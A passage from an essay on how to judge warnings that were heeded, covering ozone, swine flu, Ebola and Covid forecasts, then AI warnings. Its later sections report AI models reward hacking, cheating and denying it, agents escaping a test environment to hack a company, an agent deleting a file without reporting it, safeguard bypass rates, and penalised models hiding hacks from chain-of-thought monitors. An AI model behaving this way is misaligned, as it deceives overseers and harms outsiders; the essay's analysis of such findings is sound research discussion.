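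He is right, but anyone whose disaster failed to arrive can give the same kind of answer. It is convincing here because scientists had found the ClO in the hole and later saw ozone begin to recover in the pattern that falling chlorine should produce. The critic's premise is also partly false, since the hole did form and still opens every spring. Ozone at northern middle latitudes also fell to about 6 to 8% below its earlier average in the mid-1990s, partly because of particles from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

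The critic would have a better case against some of the health claims. In the early 1990s, newspapers reported that the hole was blinding sheep in southern Chile, but researchers who investigated found an eye infection. Estimates of the skin cancers prevented are more credible than that, but much less certain than the chemistry. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the treaty will have prevented very roughly 2 million cases by 2030. The US Environmental Protection Agency has put the figure at 443 million among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The two estimates cover different people and periods, and the larger one includes people who will be alive long after the years for which we can confidently predict emissions.

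The link between ultraviolet light and the common skin cancers is well established. Chipperfield and colleagues report that 5% more sunburning radiation should eventually lead to about 15% more squamous cell cancers and 8% more basal cell cancers if people's habits stay the same. In their model, the treaty had already prevented an increase of more than 14% in that radiation over northern Europe. They are less sure about melanoma, which kills more of the people who get it, because nobody has measured which wavelengths cause it in humans.

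The cancers also take decades to develop, and people's habits would probably have changed in that time. People who burned in half the usual time would have had good reason to wear hats and stay indoors at noon. A model that assumes unchanged habits overestimates the number of cancers by an unknown amount.

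## Pandemics: how far can a model of inaction be trusted?

Habits matter even more in an epidemic, because most epidemic viruses spread only when people meet. Many people stay at home once they hear of deaths nearby, whether or not a government tells them to. Nobody has observed a modern epidemic in which everyone carried on as usual, so estimates of what would have happened without action come mainly from models. Two influenza alarms are easier to judge, because we can tell from dates and measurements that vaccination contributed little to their mild outcomes.

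### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a new influenza virus, similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) identifies 13 soldiers who fell seriously ill, one of whom died, and estimates that up to about 230 recruits caught the virus. On 10 March a federal advisory committee decided that a pandemic was possible and recommended vaccinating the whole population. President Gerald Ford agreed. Health workers vaccinated about 45 million Americans that autumn, but the pandemic never came.

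Vaccination can't have been the reason the virus didn't spread. The last known patient with the virus entered hospital on 9 February, and nobody ever isolated it outside the base. In late February, 39 new recruits gave blood, and five weeks later none of them had developed antibodies to it. The virus had apparently died out before the committee met, and months before the first vaccination. About four-fifths of Americans never had the vaccine, and they didn't catch the virus. The army's routine practice of keeping new recruits apart may have helped to contain it, but that wasn't a response to the warning.

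In the Bayesian formula, *e* was therefore zero, so the quiet winter is the strongest evidence against the warning that a quiet outcome can provide. That evidence is still very weak if the committee used "possible" to mean a one-in-ten chance.

The vaccine did some harm. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate that the 1976 campaign caused about ten extra cases of the syndrome per million vaccinations. Guillain-Barré is a nerve disease that can cause paralysis and kills 3 to 10% of patients. These rates imply about 450 extra cases and 14 to 45 deaths among the 45 million people vaccinated. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December.

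Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the decision as insiders; Sencer had headed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that proposed the campaign. They point out that the 1918 pandemic began with a spring outbreak and spread widely only in late summer, so the virus's disappearance in February did not guarantee that it was gone for good. That was a good reason to make the vaccine but a weaker one to inject it, because it could have been stockpiled, as one committee member suggested. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, still rejected that idea thirty years later, and officials did have grounds to fear that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate. But in their memo to the health secretary, they argued that "the Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures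 better than unnecessary death and illness", which, like Ehrlich's wager, assumes that a false alarm wastes only money.

### Swine flu in 2009

In 2009 a different H1N1 virus spread around the world within months, so those who forecast a pandemic were right. The virus killed far fewer people than many had feared. While Americans were queuing for the vaccine, Slate asked whether a low death toll would mean that people had exaggerated the danger or that the vaccine had worked. It predicted that each side would choose the answer it liked.

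The evidence favours the first answer. *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID19) intervention strategies*, a briefing by an Imperial College London research centre, puts the death rate among people who fell ill at about 0.01% in 2009, against about 2% in 1918. Vaccination reduces the number of people who catch a virus, but it can't explain why the virus rarely killed unvaccinated people. Doses were also still scarce when the American autumn wave peaked in October. CDC researchers later estimated that vaccination had prevented 200 to 500 deaths in the United States, where about 12,500 people died. That is less than 4% of the deaths that would have occurred without it, so people who had expected another 1918 can't credit vaccination for the difference.

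### Ebola: a forecast with two branches

By August 2014, Ebola was spreading fast in West Africa. The next month, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues published CDC's forecasts for Liberia and Sierra Leone in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2014). Their spreadsheet tracked people day by day as they went from susceptible to incubating to infectious. They assumed that patients infected fewer people in a treatment unit, or in another setting with reduced contact and safe burial, than at home without isolation.

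Without further action or a change in people's behaviour, the two countries would report 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015. CDC estimated that only one case in 2.5 was being recorded, which would put the true number at 1.4 million. If about 70% of patients were in one of the two safer settings by late December, the epidemic would be nearly over by the same date. CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, said his "gut feeling" was that action would prevent the worst case, according to International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014).

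The World Health Organization (WHO) made a shorter-term forecast at about the same time. The table compares the forecasts with reported cases and leaves out CDC's correction for unreported ones.

| Forecast if nobody did more | Forecast cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| **WHO: three countries, early November** | 21,000 | About 13,000 |
| **CDC: Liberia, 31 October** | 23,000 | 6,525 |
| **CDC: Liberia and Sierra Leone, 20 January** | 550,000 | About 19,000 |

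The CDC model's projections for about two weeks ahead had been within 9% of the reported figures, but its January figure was 29 times too high, partly because small errors in a growth rate compound. The model projected 8,000 cases by 30 September and 550,000 cases 112 days later, which means doubling about every 18 days. If cases had doubled every 30 days, the total would have been about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues had warned that people might change their behaviour spontaneously, and that it might be better to project no more than three months ahead, but the January forecast was for almost five months ahead.

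Other modellers made the same kind of error. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, checked 22 forecasts that assumed no new measures and found that 18 were too high. Forecasts that included some way for growth to slow had errors about 90% smaller, but their accuracy doesn't show whether aid or fear slowed the epidemic.

In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, CDC's Washington and Meltzer (2015) estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. They first adjusted the share of patients in each setting, and the risk of infection there, until their model matched the reported cases. The best match had 55% of patients in the safer settings. They then reran the model with those patients at home to estimate how many more cases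 there would have been.

This breaks Worrall's rule against using the same fact twice, because the fall in cases was used to estimate how well isolation had worked. The results also fit poorly with the September forecast. Without any isolation, the adjusted model gives about 15,300 cases by 31 October, a third fewer than the original 23,000. And cases were falling with 55% of patients isolated, although the September report had said this would take about 70%. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer and other CDC staff quote a verdict that the predictions "closely matched the actual case trajectory after effective intervention". The predictions were right that the epidemic would collapse once enough patients were isolated, but they seem to have overestimated the share needed.

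Lofa County, in northern Liberia, offers better evidence because researchers had records of beds and admissions there. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* (Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues, 2017) reports that the county's treatment centre grew from 10 beds in June to about 100 by mid-August. Transmission began to decline in early August. The share of patients who sought care roughly doubled during the outbreak, and isolating patients cut the number of people they infected by about 62%. The extra beds would have done little if families had kept hiding their sick, and the paper concludes that the beds and the change in behaviour both helped.

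New cases in Lofa peaked in the week of 18 August, a month before CDC published its forecasts, so the forecasts can't have caused the decline there. They helped bring in a great deal of foreign aid, but much of it came late for Liberia. The New York Times reported in 2015 that nine of the eleven treatment units American troops had built there never had an Ebola patient. Aid probably mattered more in Sierra Leone, where the epidemic peaked later. Funk and colleagues cite an estimate that hospital beds prevented more than 50,000 cases there, though that figure also comes from a model.

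### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, a famous forecast of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Report 9* simulated individual people who met at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. It assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

| | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
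| **No measures and no change in behaviour** | 510,000 deaths | 2.2 million deaths |
| **Isolating the sick and their households, and distancing the over-70s** | About 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| **Deaths recorded by mid-2023** | Over 220,000 (whole UK) | Over 1.1 million |

The last two rows are similar by coincidence. The forecasts covered one epidemic without a vaccine, while the recorded deaths accumulated over three years of lockdowns, new variants and vaccination.

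The British government heeded the warning. On the day the report came out, Boris Johnson told people to avoid social contact, and a week later he ordered a lockdown. Nobody could test the forecast of 510,000 deaths directly, because it applied only if no one acted.

Ferguson and colleagues had called the absence of any measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour "unlikely". Newspapers tended to mention only the absence of measures. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020), for example, said that half a million people could die "with no mitigating measures at all" but did not mention spontaneous changes in behaviour. Modellers had long left these out too. A statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) notes that the studies behind Britain's influenza plans assumed no widespread change in behaviour beyond the measures they modelled.

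A textbook formula gives an idea of how much this matters. If each person infects *R* others at first, the share of people who eventually catch the virus, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − exp(−*R* × *z*)

Suppose people in a country of 65 million reduce their contacts by the same proportion throughout an epidemic that kills 0.9% of those infected.

| Voluntary cut in contacts | *R* | Share infected | Deaths |
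|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.4 | 88% | 510,000 |
| **A quarter** | 1.8 | 73% | 430,000 |
| **Half** | 1.2 | 31% | 180,000 |

The formula ignores households and age, so it gives a higher share infected than the 81% in Report 9, but its death toll is almost the same. Someone who expected people to halve their contacts without being ordered to would have forecast about a third as many deaths from the same virus.

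Researchers could check the report's other assumptions, such as its fatality rate of 0.9% among people infected. Surveys in the summer of 2020 found antibodies in about 6% of adults in England, which suggests that roughly 3.4 million people had caught the virus. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* gives 45,130 deaths in England by 1 June. That is about 1.3% of those infected, so 0.9% was not an exaggeration, although deaths in care homes pushed the 1.3% up. The surveys are also evidence against the idea that the first wave ended because too few people were left to infect.

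The report's *R* of 2.4 was probably too low. Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran the Imperial model later in 2020 and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with an *R* of about 3.5. They chose that value after seeing the deaths, but British cases had also been growing faster in March than the report assumed. With an *R* of 3.5, halving contacts would reduce the share infected only from 97% to 71%. Ferguson's team therefore made at least two errors in opposite directions by leaving out voluntary caution and underestimating how fast the virus spread.

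### Three million deaths averted?

Later that spring, several of the same researchers estimated how many deaths Europe had avoided. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, studied 11 countries up to 4 May:

1. They worked backwards from recorded deaths to the number of infections some weeks earlier.
2. They let the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, change only on dates when a government introduced a measure.
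3. They found the effect of each measure that best fitted the deaths.
4. They ran the model again without any measures and subtracted the actual deaths.

The model estimated that 3.2 million people would have died without measures, about 3.1 million more than did. NIHR Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) puts the difference at 470,000 in Britain, 690,000 in France and 630,000 in Italy. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdowns alone had cut transmission by 81%.

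Critics objected mainly to the second step. If people had started staying at home a week before a lockdown, the model could not show a gradual decline in transmission, and attributed the decline to whichever official measure came at about the right time. Most governments introduced several measures within days of each other, so small changes in how the researchers defined them could change which one appeared to have worked. Transmission also fell in Sweden, which never locked down. The model attributed this to a milder measure that, by its own estimates, had done almost nothing in the other ten countries.

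In a published commentary, Kuhbandner and Homburg called the study's reasoning circular. They were right about how it attributed the decline in transmission. The study assumed that only official measures could change transmission, so those measures were bound to account for all of the decline. But the two critics also concluded that Britain's lockdown had been useless, which doesn't follow, because a method that can't separate the effect of lockdowns from that of voluntary caution can't show that lockdowns did nothing.

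The statistician Simon Wood used a model that allowed infections in Britain to rise or fall on any date, and found that they had probably begun to fall before the lockdown of 23 March. If so, earlier advice and people's own caution had already done much to reduce transmission. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found something similar when they used American phone records to compare visits to businesses on either side of borders where the rules differed. Visits fell by about 60% overall, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that.

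Estimates of what an earlier British lockdown would have achieved also vary with the model. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing* estimated that acting one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by about 34,000 by 1 June. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its November 2025 report, preferred a figure of about 23,000 by 1 July. It also concluded that the government might have avoided a lockdown altogether if it had brought in milder measures sooner.

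The estimate of 3.2 million deaths looks too high, regardless of what kept the actual toll lower. The 11 countries have about 375 million people, so 0.85% of them would have died by early May. At the fatality rates the modellers used, most people in western Europe would have had to catch the virus within about three months. They would also have had to keep working and socialising as usual while hundreds of thousands of people died.

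Anyone judging lockdowns has to subtract the effect of voluntary caution. But some of that caution was a result of the warning, because a person who stays at home after reading about Report 9 has heeded it. Many would have stayed at home anyway once the local hospital filled up. The warning's effect is therefore limited to making people act earlier or more strongly than they would have once they saw the deaths for themselves, and none of these models estimates that.

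### The forecast for Sweden

Sweden allows a fairer test, because modellers forecast the results of the policy it was actually following. Its government closed universities and upper secondary schools, banned gatherings of more than 50 people and asked everyone to keep their distance, but left most shops, restaurants and primary schools open. In April 2020 a team based largely at Uppsala University adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden and forecast that this policy would lead to about 96,000 deaths by the summer, with a range from 52,000 to 183,000.

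By the end of June about 5,500 people had died in Sweden. The central forecast was about 17 times too high, and even the bottom of the range was more than nine times too high. Sweden didn't lock down in response to the forecast, so a lockdown can't explain the error. But Swedes had cut their contacts much more than the model assumed, mostly without legal orders.

People also cite Sweden's death toll as evidence against *Report 12* (2020), the Imperial team's projections for 202 countries. This is less fair, because the report's figures for no action explicitly left out spontaneous distancing, and people in Sweden did distance voluntarily.

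Sweden still did much worse than its neighbours in the first year. By the end of 2020, its death rate from Covid-19 was about four times Denmark's and ten times Norway's. At either neighbour's rate, Sweden would have had roughly 7,000 to 9,000 fewer deaths. Both countries locked down in March, but they had fewer infections at the time, so the lockdowns may not explain the whole difference. Over the next two years the gap narrowed, and several estimates of deaths from all causes put Sweden among the least affected countries in Europe. The comparison suggests that stricter or earlier measures would have saved thousands of Swedish lives in 2020, but it doesn't support a figure anywhere near 90,000.

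### Ranking countries before the pandemic

People also prepare for epidemics before they know which virus is coming. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked countries by how well they had prepared, with the United States first and Britain second. Both then had some of the highest Covid-19 death tolls in the rich world.

Early comparisons made the whole index look worthless or even misleading. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among European Union countries and Britain, the better-prepared ones at first tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates.

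Part of the puzzle came from the data. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributes the puzzle largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that began earlier in richer countries. Report 9 estimated the risk of death from Covid-19 at 0.03% for infected people in their twenties and 9.3% for those over 80. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports results corrected for missing deaths and for age, 300 days after each country's first case.

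| Death rate compared | Difference for each 10% rise in the index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **As reported** | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| **Corrected for missing deaths** | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| **Corrected for missing deaths and age** | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

Researchers made these corrections after seeing the puzzling result, but the corrections aren't arbitrary, because a country that tests few people will miss deaths whether or not the index is valid. Even the last interval includes no difference, however, so the link could still be due to chance. Wealth could also explain it, because rich countries tend to score well and also have better hospitals. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, therefore considered economic development alongside preparedness.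 They compared 59 countries from 2020 to 2024 using excess deaths, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict, so that they didn't have to rely on each country's count of Covid-19 deaths.

### Outbreaks that stop early

Death rates also can't show whether preparation prevented a pandemic. If a health team isolates the first few patients and no epidemic follows, there are no epidemic deaths to compare, and the virus might have died out by itself.

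Report 9's own assumptions show how often that would happen. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that infectiousness varies a lot, so that most infected people infect few others or nobody and some infect many. In the simplest calculation, the chance *s* that a chain of infections starting from one person dies out without any action satisfies

*s* = (1 + (*R* / *k*)(1 − *s*))^(−*k*)

Here *k* measures the variation, and a smaller *k* means more variation. With the report's values of 2.4 for *R* and 0.25 for *k*, *s* is about 72%. So even a virus that could kill half a million people in Britain would usually die out if it arrived with a single infected traveller. The chance that every chain dies out is about 20% with five infected travellers and about 4% with ten.

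A team that isolates ten infected travellers has therefore almost certainly prevented an epidemic, but the public sees only ten cases. The calculation also requires *R* and *k*, and when a virus is new, researchers usually estimate them from outbreaks that nobody stopped in time. The number of cases can be hard to establish too. At Fort Dix, investigators found 8 of the 13 known patients only because the army had kept blood samples from a programme monitoring a different virus.

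Occasionally another outbreak provides the missing comparison. In July 2014 a traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa. Nigerian officials traced nearly 900 contacts, and the outbreak ended after 20 cases. We have good reason to think they prevented something much worse, because the same virus was then spreading through Monrovia, the Liberian capital.

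## AI warnings so far: which were heeded and which were tested

In the autumn of 2026, critics of AI warnings compared them to Y2K and Covid-19. Strom (2026) made both comparisons in the title *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, and Lind (2026) followed eight days later with *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. In November, Smith (2026) returned to Y2K in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, though according to the subheading, the nation needs to modernize, "but safely".

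Gary Marcus is harder to place because he rejects one AI warning but gives others. In September he rejected the warning of human extinction by 2030. The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023) reports that he was already calling such threats overblown three years earlier, while urging caution about how fast companies were developing and adopting AI.

People who think the Y2K repairs worked can accept the comparison between AI and Y2K and draw the opposite conclusion. If Thomas, the Deloitte engineer, is right about Y2K, a "new Y2K" would be a real fault that people should fix in time. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, argues much as Quiggin does that the Y2K bug was real but fear created a spending frenzy.

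The Y2K warnings were right about business software but wrong about embedded chips and foreign collapse, so comparing AI warnings to Y2K isn't very informative until someone specifies which AI warning they mean. Asking who profits doesn't help much either, because Y2K consultants had a motive to exaggerate even though payroll programs did misread dates. In a second article, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) argues that AI companies are using fear to build a cartel, but he also thinks AI poses real dangers, such as government control of information.

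A warning is also hard to judge if it doesn't say what people should do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that the researcher didn't say. If governments pass a few laws and 2030 goes by without a catastrophe, nobody will be able to tell whether those laws were the kind of action he had in mind. We can already examine the records of several narrower warnings.

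### Models that cheat

In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues warned about "reward hacking" in their paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a score, or reward, for doing a task well, and a system may find a way to get the score without doing the task. One of the paper's examples was a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so might close its eyes instead of cleaning. The paper predicted that the problem would become more common as AI agents and their environments grew more complex.

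OpenAI published a real example that December. It had trained a system to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat went round in circles hitting the same few targets, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

Developers have known about this warning for ten years and have not managed to prevent the behaviour, so we can judge the warning by what happened. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. It defined cheating as going outside the scope of the task or breaking an explicit rule. All five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records, and it regards its figures as lower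 bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating when it reviewed old test records, and it had people check each successful case. One type of cheating is "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a problem by finding information that should not have been available during the test.

Some of this cheating has affected outsiders. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

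The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

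| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| **Grok 4.7** | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The warning that AI systems would exploit flaws in their tasks has come true. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also expected the problem to grow with complexity, but the evidence for that is mixed. Today's agents do far more complicated things than steer a boat in a video game, yet models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most capable, took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test.

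One explanation is that those companies heeded the warning and trained their models not to cheat. Lakatos would have asked what else this explanation predicts. A company's cheating rate should drop when it starts such training, and companies that do less of it should have higher rates for equally capable models. Google's two models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a high rate is not inevitable. But one is a newer generation, and "Flash" is Google's name for its smaller, faster models, so we can't attribute the difference to training against cheating. A developer could provide better evidence by publishing rates for the same model before and after that training.

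A more worrying explanation is that some models recognise when they are being tested. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised them, but could still notice that a task looks artificial.

It is harder to tell whether cheating of this kind leads to anything worse. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes the claim in its title, and InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. The study is some evidence that cheating leads to worse behavior. Someone who expects no catastrophe can still accept all of Gray Swan's figures, much as someone who expected 20 deaths from the engineer's flood could accept her gauge readings.

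### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023, Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI systems might be able to fill in the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. Unlike the warning about cheating, this one led companies to restrict their models before any such attack had occurred.

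Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies called this a precaution. Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model had reached the level at which its own rules required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definite evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

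The main safeguard is a set of "classifiers", separate AI models that read users' questions and the main model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic had tested an early version with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. About 86% of the attempts succeeded without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% when they were in place.

The companies' own statements leave open whether the danger was real. Researchers had tested it in several ways.

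| Date | What researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **January 2024** | RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan a biological attack, some with an AI model and some with only the internet | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| **January 2024** | OpenAI gave biology tasks to 50 experts and 50 students, half of them with GPT-4 | Slightly better answers with GPT-4, but not significantly so |
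| **April 2025** | SecureBio and others set practical virology questions | OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, and expert virologists 22% on questions in their own specialities |
| **May 2025** | Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Average scores of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet |
| **Summer 2025** | Active Site, a research group, had 153 novices attempt laboratory work similar to the steps for making a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI models and 6.6% with only the internet |

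Results on the written tests changed a lot between early 2024 and mid-2025, roughly when Amodei had predicted. He made the forecast before anyone ran the tests, so it deserves some credit. His company designed and scored one of them, using small groups of participants, but the virology result came from outside the company.

The laboratory trial is the strongest evidence on the other side. Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so almost everyone failed with or without AI help. The group with AI models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the data are compatible with anything from a small handicap to a considerable advantage. So by 2025 models could supply expert knowledge, but researchers had not shown that this knowledge would enable a beginner to complete the practical work. Later models may do better, and a trained biologist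 may gain more from them than a novice.

No one is known to have carried out a large biological attack with AI help, but this tells us little about whether the warning was right. Suppose that, if it was right, there was a 5% chance of an attack by now without safeguards, and that the safeguards halved that chance. The likelihood ratio is then 0.975, and someone who began with a 50% probability that the warning was right should fall to 49%. Without safeguards, they would also fall to about 49%. Mass-casualty biological attacks were extremely rare before AI because very few people have both the wish and the means, and a warning that AI makes them somewhat less rare could be right for decades without one occurring.

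For the same reason, the companies can't cite the lack of an attack as proof that their safeguards work. Direct tests are more useful. For Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan reports a 6.2% chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards against biological misuse. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 72% chance of getting through at least once. Attempts usually aren't independent, and a company may close the account of someone who keeps trying, but the safeguards are plainly less effective than one would guess from 6.2%.

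Models that anyone can download provide a partial comparison group. A user with some technical skill can retrain such a model to stop it refusing requests, and no company monitors what the user asks. Some of these models can very probably now do what Claude Opus 4 could do in 2025. Once one can, the safeguards on commercial models no longer keep that ability from a determined attacker. A long period without attacks from then on would be slightly stronger evidence about the hazard, but still weak, because such attackers are rare. Companies could add better evidence by reporting how many serious attempts they had blocked and how they distinguished these from questions asked by students and vaccine researchers.

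### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers tested this approach in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025; CoT stands for "chain of thought") by having GPT-4o, an older model, monitor a newer one on programming tasks. GPT-4o was much better at spotting reward hacking when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results. In one kind of cheating, the model left a test early so that it appeared to have passed. The monitor caught 60% of these cases from the actions alone and 95% with the reasoning, according to *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), from the Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞.

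The researchers tried penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model still cheated, though somewhat less, and no longer mentioned it. They advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning. In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere also urged developers to take care not to lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

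This warning is easy to heed because developers only have to refrain from doing something. But if they all refrain, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and a sceptic might say the 2025 result was peculiar to one company's model. A Google training run provided a comparison by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's reasoning during that run.

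Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Over the same period, features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

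These percentages measure different things. Combined, they imply that the number of hacks rose by 26% from start to end, if the features in the solutions are a fair guide to that number.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| **All hacks** | 100 | 126 |
| **Mentioned in the reasoning** | 89 | 80 |
| **Not mentioned** | 11 | 46 |

By this rough calculation, the hacks the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, and the unmentioned ones quadrupled. The 61% figure measures a fall in the use of certain words, and it exaggerates the decline in open hacking.

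Google also had a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and there the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much less likely that mentions fade as a matter of course during training. The comparison is limited because it involved a small run that was not part of any production model, and Google analysed it after the event instead of designing an experiment. But the researchers had issued their warning a year and a half earlier, predicting that mentions would fall without a matching fall in hacking. Someone who thought that penalising talk of cheating would also stop the cheating had reason to expect both to fall.

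The result supports the advice not to penalise reasoning, but unpenalised reasoning may still be incomplete. The same Japanese site describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic added hints about the answers to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Developers who heed the warning keep a way of catching misbehaviour, but it is imperfect and they could easily make it worse.

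### GPT-2, withheld and then released

People who think AI companies raise false alarms often cite GPT-2. OpenAI announced this text-writing model in February 2019 but released only a small version. It said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI also said it wasn't sure this was the right decision and called the decision an experiment. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release.

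For nine months this warning was at least partly heeded. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, had already published their own model of the same size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The software company Salesforce had released a slightly larger one in September.

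After that, anyone could use such a model, so it was fair again to judge the warning by what happened. When OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. No flood of fake news written with GPT-2 followed in the next year.

OpenAI could not credit the delay with preventing the harm, because its action was too small by the warning's own standard. It used the nine months to study misuse and to build a detector, which identified text from the full model about 95% of the time. But few websites used the detector, and OpenAI itself said that other researchers could reproduce the model, so the delay could not have kept it from people who wanted to misuse it.

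The claim about what GPT-2 could do has proved more accurate than the claim about what people would do with it. In October 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used one of the smaller versions to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all comments received. When he later asked people to tell such comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss told the officials what he had done and asked them to disregard the comments. Hardly anyone seems to have used GPT-2 in this way with malicious intent.

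Some of the predicted abuse came later, with better models. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert propaganda campaigns that used its models, in some cases to write comments and articles in several languages, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. OpenAI's general warning in 2019 about machine-written text, which gave no date, can fairly be described as right but early. That doesn't justify its decision about GPT-2, which depended on the danger of that particular model.

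The release turned out to do little harm, and it let outsiders study the model. A developer can't safely run the same test on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

### Encryption flaws that nobody has published

The newest warning is about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. This warning is also the hardest for outsiders to check because the people who gave it are keeping the evidence secret.

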